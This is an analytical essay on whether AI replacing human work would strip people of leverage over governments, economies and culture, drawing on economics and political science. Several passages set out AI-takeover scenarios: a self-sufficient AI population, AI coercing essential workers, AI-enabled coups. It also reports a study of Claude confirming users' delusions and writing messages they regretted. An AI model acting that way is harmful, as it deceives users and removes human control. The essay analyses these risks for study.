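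Wages then depend on the cost of reproducing a person's work with computing. If the computing needed to do an accountant's job for a year could otherwise produce $80,000 of output, no employer would pay an accountant more than $80,000. That cap would stay the same even if better computing made the economy a thousand times larger. Supplementary work done by people pays less than the cap, because employers would otherwise automate it. Labor's share of income therefore tends toward zero as the economy grows, even if everyone still has a job.

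How soon that happens depends partly on how fast computing capacity grows and how much of it is needed to reproduce human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion brains, and at that point the labor share could still be as high as one half. At 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which Restrepo gives as a possible long-run figure, the labor share would be less than a trillionth of a trillionth. It could fall much sooner if reproducing someone's work takes far less computing than imitating their brain, as it does for arithmetic.

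Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

The path to this future could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the main constraint, firms adopt AI gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in employment. Workers with a rare skill may earn high wages until AI can do the last of their tasks, and then see their pay suddenly fall.

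Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo concluded AI won't automate most human work because that work isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, writing that much of today's work "may never be automated". Neither version is very reassuring about people's influence. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." An institution could employ millions of people without depending on them, so continued high employment would not prove that the dependence Kulveit and colleagues care about still existed.

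### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, their invited comments on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing could reproduce all work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so a machine that ran faster would not be a substitute. But they don't think this would prevent human labor from losing its economic importance. For that to happen, AI would only need to do a set of tasks that is enough, by itself, to keep output growing without limit.

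This is a weaker requirement than the capability premise. If sport, religion and live music are not needed for growth, people could keep doing all of them while AI ran an economy that did not depend on human work. The requirement may still be very demanding, because nobody knows how many tasks such an economy would need. A set that included mining, power generation, chipmaking, research and the maintenance they require could be most of the work people do today.

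Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling computing and labor would double output. Rare minerals and people's preferences could both limit growth. As people get richer, they spend their money differently, and some may want creative or challenging work for its own sake, which full automation would take away.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to one where AI can do everything, but the world already has a lot of automation, and moving from there to full automation might reduce wages. Wages have tended to fall when machines have taken over the most expert parts of a job. They add that the shareholders of AI companies might become powerful enough to change how the economy distributes income, so workers might not receive even what their work adds to output. Restrepo's prediction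 about total wages assumes a competitive market, which is one of the institutions that gradual disempowerment might erode.

Their last objection is to Restrepo's assumption that computing grows without limit. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. But algorithms have limits too, and without further gains in efficiency, more computing costs more money.

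Automation may therefore be possible long before it is worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers only computer vision, but if it holds for AI more widely, the economy could stay dependent on people long after AI was technically able to replace them.

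### Whether new tasks will keep people needed

So far, people have found new work as machines took over the old. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, give a reason this might continue. Automation lowers wages relative to the cost of machines, which makes it less profitable to automate further and more profitable to invent tasks in which people have an advantage. Automation and the creation of new tasks can balance, leaving labor's share of income stable, but if capital is cheap enough in the long run, firms automate everything.

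New tasks could greatly affect labor's share of income. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. These numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate how many new tasks AI will create. We cannot reliably infer that from history either. According to a summary of Korinek's talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and it did so during a period when human labor was what limited production.

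One reply, from Korinek and Suh, is that innovation mostly recombines basic abilities people have always had. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do each of these, it can do the new job as soon as the job appears.

Korinek and Suh's argument answers the objection that people will always move on to work nobody has yet imagined, but only if there is a fixed list of basic abilities and AI has all of them. If AI lacks even one, a new job might depend on it. Combining abilities can also be difficult. An AI might write good instructions and judge results well, yet lose track of a project's purpose over several months. Korinek and Suh count tracking a plan as another task, which keeps their argument consistent but makes the list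 harder to complete.

In favor of new tasks, Nottingham points out that many people now have jobs that are narrow versions of what a scribe or philosopher once did, and that their ancestors would have considered all of that less than 1% of work. If small categories can keep expanding like this, the few tasks left to humans might one day occupy most workers. Jones and Tonetti instead use a model in which farmers have always had to till the soil, and the ox and the satellite-guided tractor are new ways of doing it. They also point out that when every task is essential, adding another can reduce output, because it adds another weak link.

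The other reply, which Nottingham finds sobering, is that high wages attract automation. In the worked example with 1,000 machines, σ of 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, labor receives 93% of income and seems secure. But a worker costs about 12,000 times as much as a machine, so a system that needed 10,000 machines to do one person's job would still be cheaper. The more the economy depends on a few human tasks, the more profitable it is to automate them.

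*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes this pressure in a model where automation depends on accumulated data. In the model, bottlenecks protect workers but also give firms the strongest reason to replace them. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy ends up fully automated and the capital share approaches 100%, regardless of the initial amount of data and even if some tasks benefit from data much more than others. Automation has no stable stopping point because the costs of doing the remaining tasks with labor and with capital never settle into balance.

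The incentive argument is a good reason to doubt that a few highly paid tasks would protect people forever, but an incentive to automate a task doesn't guarantee that anyone can. Hospitals have long had a reason to automate surgery because surgeons are well paid, yet surgeons still perform it. The model reaches full automation because it assumes that more data always helps enough, which might not be true of tasks that are rare or that depend on people's trust. AI could make the argument stronger by doing part of the engineering itself, because it would then take less time to automate each new human task. New tasks would keep people needed only if people found valuable ones at least as fast as AI learned to do them.

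## Evidence that states listen to the people they need

If AI made human work much less valuable, people would lose only the influence that came from their work. The dependence claim is that most of their influence comes from it. States are a good test of this claim because some governments have needed their people much less than others, and political scientists have compared them for decades.

### Why governments need cooperation

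Kulveit and colleagues draw on two social scientists, Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi. Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. The concessions rulers made included parliaments and legal rights. Levi argued that governments also rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to. A tax office that can audit only one return in a hundred depends on most of the other 99 being honest, and people are more willing to pay if they think the government is keeping its side of the bargain.

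But governments can also take what they need. In Tilly's history, Russia's rulers took soldiers and grain by force from peasants who were not free to leave. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, migrants do most of the work, but they can't vote and the government can deport them. Citizens, whose labor the economy needs much less, get free schooling and health care. The migrants are essential as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them.

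So people gain influence from a government's need for them only if they can refuse to cooperate and are hard to replace when they do. This narrows the dependence claim, but AI is still just as much of a threat, because merely having AI ready to replace strikers could take away their leverage.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the dependence claim to governments and companies that earn their money from AI. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who stays in power. AI that could do most jobs would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

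They base the idea on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be less democratic than other countries. Most governments build schools, roads and courts partly because these make citizens more productive, which brings in more tax. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would get no such return. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to pay those teachers.

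Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies). Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes' share rose toward those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. This sign is imperfect because corporate taxes could also rise during a boom in companies that employ many people.

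They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, so governments have a reason to develop other industries, but AI would not. Oil states also still need soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. The second difference requires much more capable AI than the first, since a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies long before AI could run its army.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful, whereas Drago and Laine think present incentives lead to it by default.

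One of their weaker examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals and is still one of the world's poorest countries. Untapped minerals don't bring in revenue, and the country has been through long wars. Governments that have had large incomes from oil are better evidence.

### Oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim population share and whether it was an established member of the OECD. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other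 farm products did not.

The contrast with farming fits the dependence claim, because farms employ far more people than oil fields do. But farm income also goes mostly to private sellers, while oil income goes mostly to the state, and we can't tell from Ross's comparison which difference matters.

Oil income frees a government from its taxpayers, but it also lets rulers buy support and pay for police and soldiers, which would help them even if they still needed everyone's work. Ross tried to separate these effects. When he accounted for each government's revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. Taxes seem to matter, but most of the effect remained unexplained. Ross also quotes a skeptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts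 but not pressure for democracy.

Countries with oil may also differ from other countries in ways that nobody has measured. For example, a badly run state might fail to develop other industries, leaving it reliant on oil, and also fail to become democratic. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant under a method that compares each country only with itself over time.

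Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. This comparison removes the influence of a country's fixed traits, such as its geography. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela should have become less democratic as its oil income grew. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and found only eight in which resource wealth might have harmed democracy. In 19 others, resource wealth and democracy tended to rise together, and the remaining 26 had no clear pattern. In their main analysis of 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy.

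In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until about 1970, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil does harm by giving governments an independent income, the harm should begin only around the early 1970s.

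That is roughly what Andersen and Ross found. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without it. Comparing each oil state with its own past hides this difference, because the average oil state did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more.

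Andersen and Ross's point about the missing comparison group is convincing. Ross was defending his own earlier result, but they used their opponents' data. Their explanation for the change is less certain. They admit they can't prove that government takeovers caused it, and the turning point also falls near the start of a worldwide wave of democratization. The effect is also modest. Even with 1984 as the turning point, which gives a much larger effect than 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years.

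The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

If Andersen and Ross are right about the timing, the effect of an AI boom on a government depends on who gets the money. If all the profits went to foreign companies, the government would still depend on its taxpayers, and it might run short of money if they lost their jobs.

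### Norway and Oman

Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. Norway is the usual example of a democracy that did well with oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press, when it discovered oil. Its government saved much of the oil income in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

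Oman had no comparable institutions when oil money began to arrive. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 and kept control of the government for almost 50 years, but he spent heavily on public services. Child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy, had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Most of its people stayed extremely poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

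Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare AI to oil in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Omanis did lack a say in government, so their situation was closer to relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea's was closer to absolute disempowerment.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's government fought a rebellion in the south of the country until the mid-1970s, so it had good reason to keep the rest of the population content. Equatorial Guinea's rulers felt no such pressure and kept the money for a small circle. On this account, Oman's government provided hospitals because it feared revolt, whether or not it needed Omanis' work.

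Norway is a more hopeful example, but it is only a partial test of a democracy that does not depend on its people. If oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, most of the rest still depends on people working and spending. Norwegians had also been holding their government to account for decades before oil production began.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Unlike oil, which reduces a government's need for its people, a mass war increases it. If the dependence claim is right, governments should make concessions when they need millions of soldiers.

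Many did. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass mobilization led to demands for higher taxes on the rich, so that those who were not risking their lives would at least pay more. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they examined two centuries of inheritance taxes, comparing changes in countries that had mobilized or extended the vote with changes in countries that had not. They found very strong evidence that mobilization raised the taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. Juliana Londoño Vélez, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), concludes that progressive income tax (which takes a larger share from the rich) came from war and not from democracy. In that study, top tax rates rose substantially with wars in which more than 2% of the population served.

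But governments may simply have needed the money. Some owed more than 150% of GDP after the world wars, and the rich had the most to tax. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, distinguished between the two explanations by comparing places within Britain that shared the same national debt but had lost different numbers of men.

Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. In elections between 1918 and 1935, each extra percentage point in that rate went with an extra 0.47 percentage points of the vote for left-wing parties. In 424 parliamentary votes on tax, MPs from places with more deaths were also more likely to support taxing the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed such taxes.

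This is good evidence that wartime sacrifice led to concessions, but it only partly supports the dependence claim. The war was over, so people could no longer pressure the state by refusing to fight. The state's need for soldiers had given them a grievance and a strong moral argument, but they got what they wanted by voting, which is explicit alignment. Such grievances also don't always lead to demands for equality. Tchaouchev notes that in Germany, places with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

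A model by the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni is closer to the dependence claim. A ruling elite can force men into an army but can't easily force them to fight hard. The elite can promise them a share of the country's wealth, but they may suspect it will break the promise once the war is won. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it themselves. In the model, democracy emerges only under a moderate threat from abroad. If the threat is small, the elite doesn't need to concede anything, and if it is very large, the elite will need its soldiers again, so they can trust its promises without the vote.

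The rich can also resist concessions. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. Companies made rich by AI might block concessions in the same way.

The decline of mass armies is perhaps the nearest historical parallel to AI, since technology reduced the need for people in one important role. According to a summary of Scheve and Stasavage's later book by Canadians for Tax Fairness, wars came to need fewer soldiers and the old case for taxing the rich stopped persuading people. EuropeNow's review of the book, *Taxing the Rich*, describes supporters of these taxes as on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. People lost one source of leverage and, with it, some of what they had won. They kept the vote, but they also kept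 their jobs, so this precedent can't settle whether they would keep the vote if they were no longer needed as soldiers or workers.

### Revolt and obedience

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that governments make concessions because of the threat of revolution. Their reasoning resembles Ticchi and Vindigni's, with a crowd in place of an army. A government can promise reforms and then abandon them once the crowd goes home, but extending the vote is a way to make the promise last.

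If governments respond mainly to the threat of revolt, replacing workers with AI would not be enough to make them stop listening, because people don't need jobs to revolt. Governments would also need something like automated security forces, which could put down a revolt without relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

Kulveit and colleagues include revolt among the things that keep governments in check, and one could count not rebelling as a form of cooperation that states need. But the dependence claim would then be that governments respond to anyone who can help or harm them, which is probably true but doesn't imply that people lose their influence when AI takes their jobs.

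In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) questions whether public services are concessions. Most children in Europe and Latin America were already in primary school before their countries became democracies, so rulers were not building schools to win votes. Paglayan argues that they wanted to teach obedience. Frederick II of Prussia wanted village teachers to educate children enough that they would "neither steal nor murder", but not so much that they would leave for the cities.

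To test this, Paglayan examined school enrollment in 40 countries between 1828 and 2015. In countries that had a civil war, about 20% of children were in primary school before the war, and Paglayan estimates that the war raised this by 11 percentage points in the long run. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government focused on building schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan finds that attempts to appease the rebels, the needs of industry and wars with other countries do not explain this. Chilean politicians argued that schools would improve the morals of the masses and so prevent another civil war.

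Kulveit and colleagues explain public education by the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers, then cite Paglayan's article to support the idea that universal public education can be seen as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens. The article supports that idea only in the broad sense that a state needs its people not to rebel. It doesn't support the explanation about workers and soldiers, which Paglayan presents as a rival theory that leaves much unexplained. England led the Industrial Revolution but was late to provide mass schooling, while Prussia introduced it before it had much industry.

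Paglayan's findings suggest that states may respond to their dependence on people by trying to control them. Schools also taught useful skills, and many pupils no doubt benefited, but that was often not the main reason rulers paid for them. A government that feared its citizens might therefore keep funding schools after it stopped needing workers, so the funding would not show that it was serving its citizens' interests.

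Paglayan's theory has limits too, since Paglayan accepts that industry explains some later expansions of schooling, such as those in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s, and that wars between states helped spread it in 19th-century Europe. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* adds that almost all white men in the United States could already vote when the movement for public schools began in the 1830s. Different governments seem to have built schools for different reasons, and the need for workers was only one of them.

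### Oil states still need some of their people

The citizens of oil states mostly still work, and their economies would be much poorer without them. If oil has nevertheless made some of their governments less accountable, AI could do the same well before it could replace nearly all workers. This kind of harm depends on how much of the government's revenue comes from people, and that share could fall a long way while most people still had jobs. Whether AI would replace that revenue depends on how governments tax it.

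Ross's results also suggest that oil starts to harm democracy before a government gets nearly all its income from it, because in his model each additional barrel does less damage than the one before. The harm is greatest in poor countries. An oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by about 0.9 points out of 10 if its average income were $800, but by less than 0.2 if it were $8,000.

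Oil wealth has not, however, led to anything like the permanent loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Nigeria and Indonesia both moved toward democracy in the late 1990s despite their oil. A government that has become less dependent on its people can also become more dependent again. Jordan relied on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, and when both declined in the 1980s, its government came under more pressure for political representation.

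Even a rich oil state needs the people who produce its oil. Before 1979, Iran's government spent much of its oil income on its military. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and the shah fled in January 1979. Oil workers were a small part of the population, but they did a bottleneck task, and the government had no one to replace them.

The revolution transferred power from one group of people to another, as has happened in every oil state where a government has fallen, though it did not give Iranians a government they could easily control. Oil has made some rulers less dependent on the public, but they have still needed engineers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. To make the loss of human influence permanent, AI would have to replace these workers as well.

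## How much replacement each conclusion needs

How much human labor AI must replace depends on whose loss of influence is at issue, because a government can badly need some of its people and hardly need the rest. In 1978, for example, Iran's oil workers had leverage that most Iranians lacked. The argument has at least four possible conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | What AI must take over | Physical work and repair | Soldiering |
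|---|---|---|---|
| Some workers lose bargaining power | Enough of one occupation's tasks to outlast a strike | Only if the occupation is a physical one | None |
| Most citizens lose leverage over the state | Enough work to replace their taxes, enough policing to stop a revolt, or both | Some | Much of it, where revolt is the main check |
| Humanity's share of influence shrinks | Decisions in companies, governments and culture | None | None |
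| All people permanently lose control | Every task that an AI economy and its defense depend on | All that these need | All of it |

Workers can lose bargaining power to an AI that does their job badly. Suppose a bank's phone staff go on strike. If AI can handle six calls in ten, customers will complain, but the bank may be able to hold out until the strikers run out of savings. Workers elsewhere, whom AI can't replace, keep their bargaining power.

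Citizens as a whole have more to bargain with. Their position can weaken while most of them still have jobs, as in oil states, but they probably wouldn't lose most of their leverage unless they also lost the ability to threaten a revolt.

Humanity's share of influence can shrink without any robots, because AI only has to take over decisions. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines an AI that runs a whole society while people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't accept this, and they would be in a position to refuse because the AI would depend on their physical labor.

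A small fall in humanity's share of influence would be hard to measure and not very alarming. If AI approves bank loans, that share has presumably fallen a little already. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end civilization or human control, represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1. It offers no calibrated scale, and it says people would have to judge which kinds of influence matter.

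For permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has described a milestone that would remove one of those means, the power to stop working. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a "completely self-sufficient AI population" in January 2026 as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Just to stay switched on, it would need robots to maintain power lines and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Reaching the milestone would require the robots to be in place, as well as AI that could do all this.

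### When AI does 95% of jobs

Suppose a country has 100 million jobs and AI does 95 million of them. Of the 5 million people still working, 2 million run and repair the power grid, 1 million make chips and 2 million are soldiers.

The grid technicians would have enormous leverage. If they stopped work, faults would accumulate until data centers lost power, and the AI doing everyone else's jobs would stop too. Fortune (2026) reports that jobs in the power sector often require three to four years of training, so the government couldn't quickly replace the strikers. Such workers are already scarce. Goldman Sachs estimates that the US power and grid industry will need about 500,000 more workers by 2030. The industry needs 65,000 people to enter energy apprenticeships each year, but only 45,000 did in 2024.

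A strike by chip makers would take longer to do harm, since existing chips might keep running for years, but chip makers could be even harder to replace. Timothy Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will find it profitable to train AI on this knowledge, or that AI will learn well enough to discover it by trial and error. If she is right, the chip makers will lose their leverage, but by then the country will have automated more than 95% of its jobs.

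The soldiers could take power. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought.

The 95 million people whose jobs AI has taken have no such leverage. They have no work to withhold, and the government can tax AI companies instead of them. They can march on the capital, but the outcome depends on whether the soldiers will shoot. Some could train as grid technicians, but if many did, the existing technicians would become easier to replace and might lose leverage too, and the majority would gain little.

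The 5 million might use their leverage to protect everyone else, or only to help themselves. A 2026 pay dispute at Samsung Electronics is a small example of workers helping themselves. A union had threatened a general strike from May 21, and its leader, Choi Seung-ho, had said that an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won in operating profit. The two sides reached a deal on May 20 (Kwon 2026, in the Korean news site iNews24). The deal gave memory-chip staff a special bonus linked to the company's performance, while staff in the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances got 6 million won. The South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) describes the gap as 100-fold.

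Leverage may not fully explain the gap. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* that Samsung attributes it to the two divisions' different financial results. Chip staff received no performance bonus in 2023, when their division lost about 15 trillion won. Choi told parliament that the union had not bargained on the assumption that it would strike. Still, a threat to stop production gives workers more leverage when the product is very profitable.

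Other workers also resisted being left behind. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes unions in the car, shipbuilding and other heavy industries demanding a share of profits and protection against AI. But those workers still had jobs, so they could threaten to strike, an option the 95 million did not have.

In this country, most people could lose their power even if AI could not replace nearly all human labor. But people as a group could still shut down the machine economy, and they would lose that ability only if AI could also do the jobs of the last 5 million workers.

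Coercion is a possible exception. Planned Obsolescence says that AI systems could plausibly keep control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If AI replaced the soldiers first, whoever commanded the AI, or the AI itself, could force the technicians and chip makers to keep working. Guards can make a technician turn up, but they can't easily tell whether she is really looking for the fault. An AI that understood the job could check. This would require less automation than replacing everyone, but it would be less secure, because workers would have repeated chances to sabotage the system. Everyone would lose control permanently only if AI could do every essential task or the coercion never failed.

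### The state, the economy and culture

A government might escape popular pressure by automating only its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that armies, police forces and intelligence services restrain governments. If a government mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or fail to defend it when others revolt. They can also refuse orders, as individuals or as whole organizations. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints and make protest less effective.

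This worry is older than the gradual disempowerment argument. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force without needing citizen soldiers to cooperate, and described this as a greater long-term danger than robot weapons that kill the wrong people by mistake.

A ruler might not need to automate the whole army. If it takes 100,000 soldiers to hold the capital against protesters, many will have friends and relatives in the crowd. If drones and cameras reduce that number to 2,000, the ruler can choose the soldiers carefully and pay them well, although each one also becomes harder to replace.

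Much of the work of repression isn't physical. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research finding that authoritarian rulers often manipulate information because it costs less than open repression. They also use harassment and threats to deter opposition before it spreads. Without controlling any robots, AI could read a country's messages and pick out whom to threaten.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because these states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and because AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime. Forethought thinks leaders could make AI more reliably loyal than any human, though it also expects pressure to make military AI obey the law. If *Algorithmic A-Legality* is right, dictators have a good reason to hesitate before relying on AI. That would not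 necessarily protect citizens, since an AI army that disobeys its ruler has no particular reason to obey the public.

Governments also may not be able to automate coercion before most other work. Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can replace manual laborers as well as soldiers. If soldiering turns out to be as hard to automate as plumbing, the state's threshold may not be much lower than the economy's.

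A government with an automated army would still need its people if its economy depended on human labor, but they might have no more political voice than the Russian peasants Tilly describes.

An economy can do without people only if AI covers a very wide range of tasks. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people a largely automated economy would still need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, with AI directing them and millions of robots doing the rest. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. The robots must also be durable and easy to repair, because one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor won't replace a miner.

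Accordingly, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. But even 80 million essential workers would be only 1% of humanity. Lee's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that everyone will soon become unnecessary, but a much weaker reason to think most people will remain necessary.

Cotra also expects a period when people still do some scattered tasks and nobody is sure how hard those workers would be to replace. The workers might not discover how much leverage they have until they strike.

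Displacing people from culture would take different abilities. AI would have to create ideas, spread them and select which ones survive. Kulveit and colleagues consider all three. In music, for example, AI could write the songs and recommendation software could decide who hears them. Neither task requires a robot or an AI that can do most office jobs.

Selection would be the hardest role to take from people, as long as they remained the audience. People could stop making culture and still influence it through what they listen to, read and watch, because a song that everyone skips won't spread far. However, Duvenaud's clickbait example shows that these choices can be a poor guide to what people value. People would lose this influence if AI systems became the main audience for one another's work. Their influence also depends partly on their place in the economy, because an audience with no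 income is worth little to advertisers.

### Losing influence without losing a job

People can also hand decisions to AI while they still have jobs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

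The study is about "situational disempowerment", which happens when people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions.

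The table combines the severe rates in Anthropic's summary of the study with the rates at which people appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their values.

| What AI might distort | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
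| Value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of actual distortion can be more common than severe potential because they come from conversations with moderate potential as well as severe. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will never tell the chatbot.

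Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential became more common over that period, but the researchers couldn't determine why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to others, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values.

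The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show what happened to a person afterwards. An AI model produced the ratings, and although more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The study also doesn't compare these users with people who asked a friend or an astrologer instead, some of whom would have received equally bad advice.

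Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual cases could add up to a larger shift. People will probably compete with AI users before they compete with AI working alone. If AI users win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less well, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. For example, a newspaper might keep all its columnists but find that the ones who let AI form their opinions publish three times as much.

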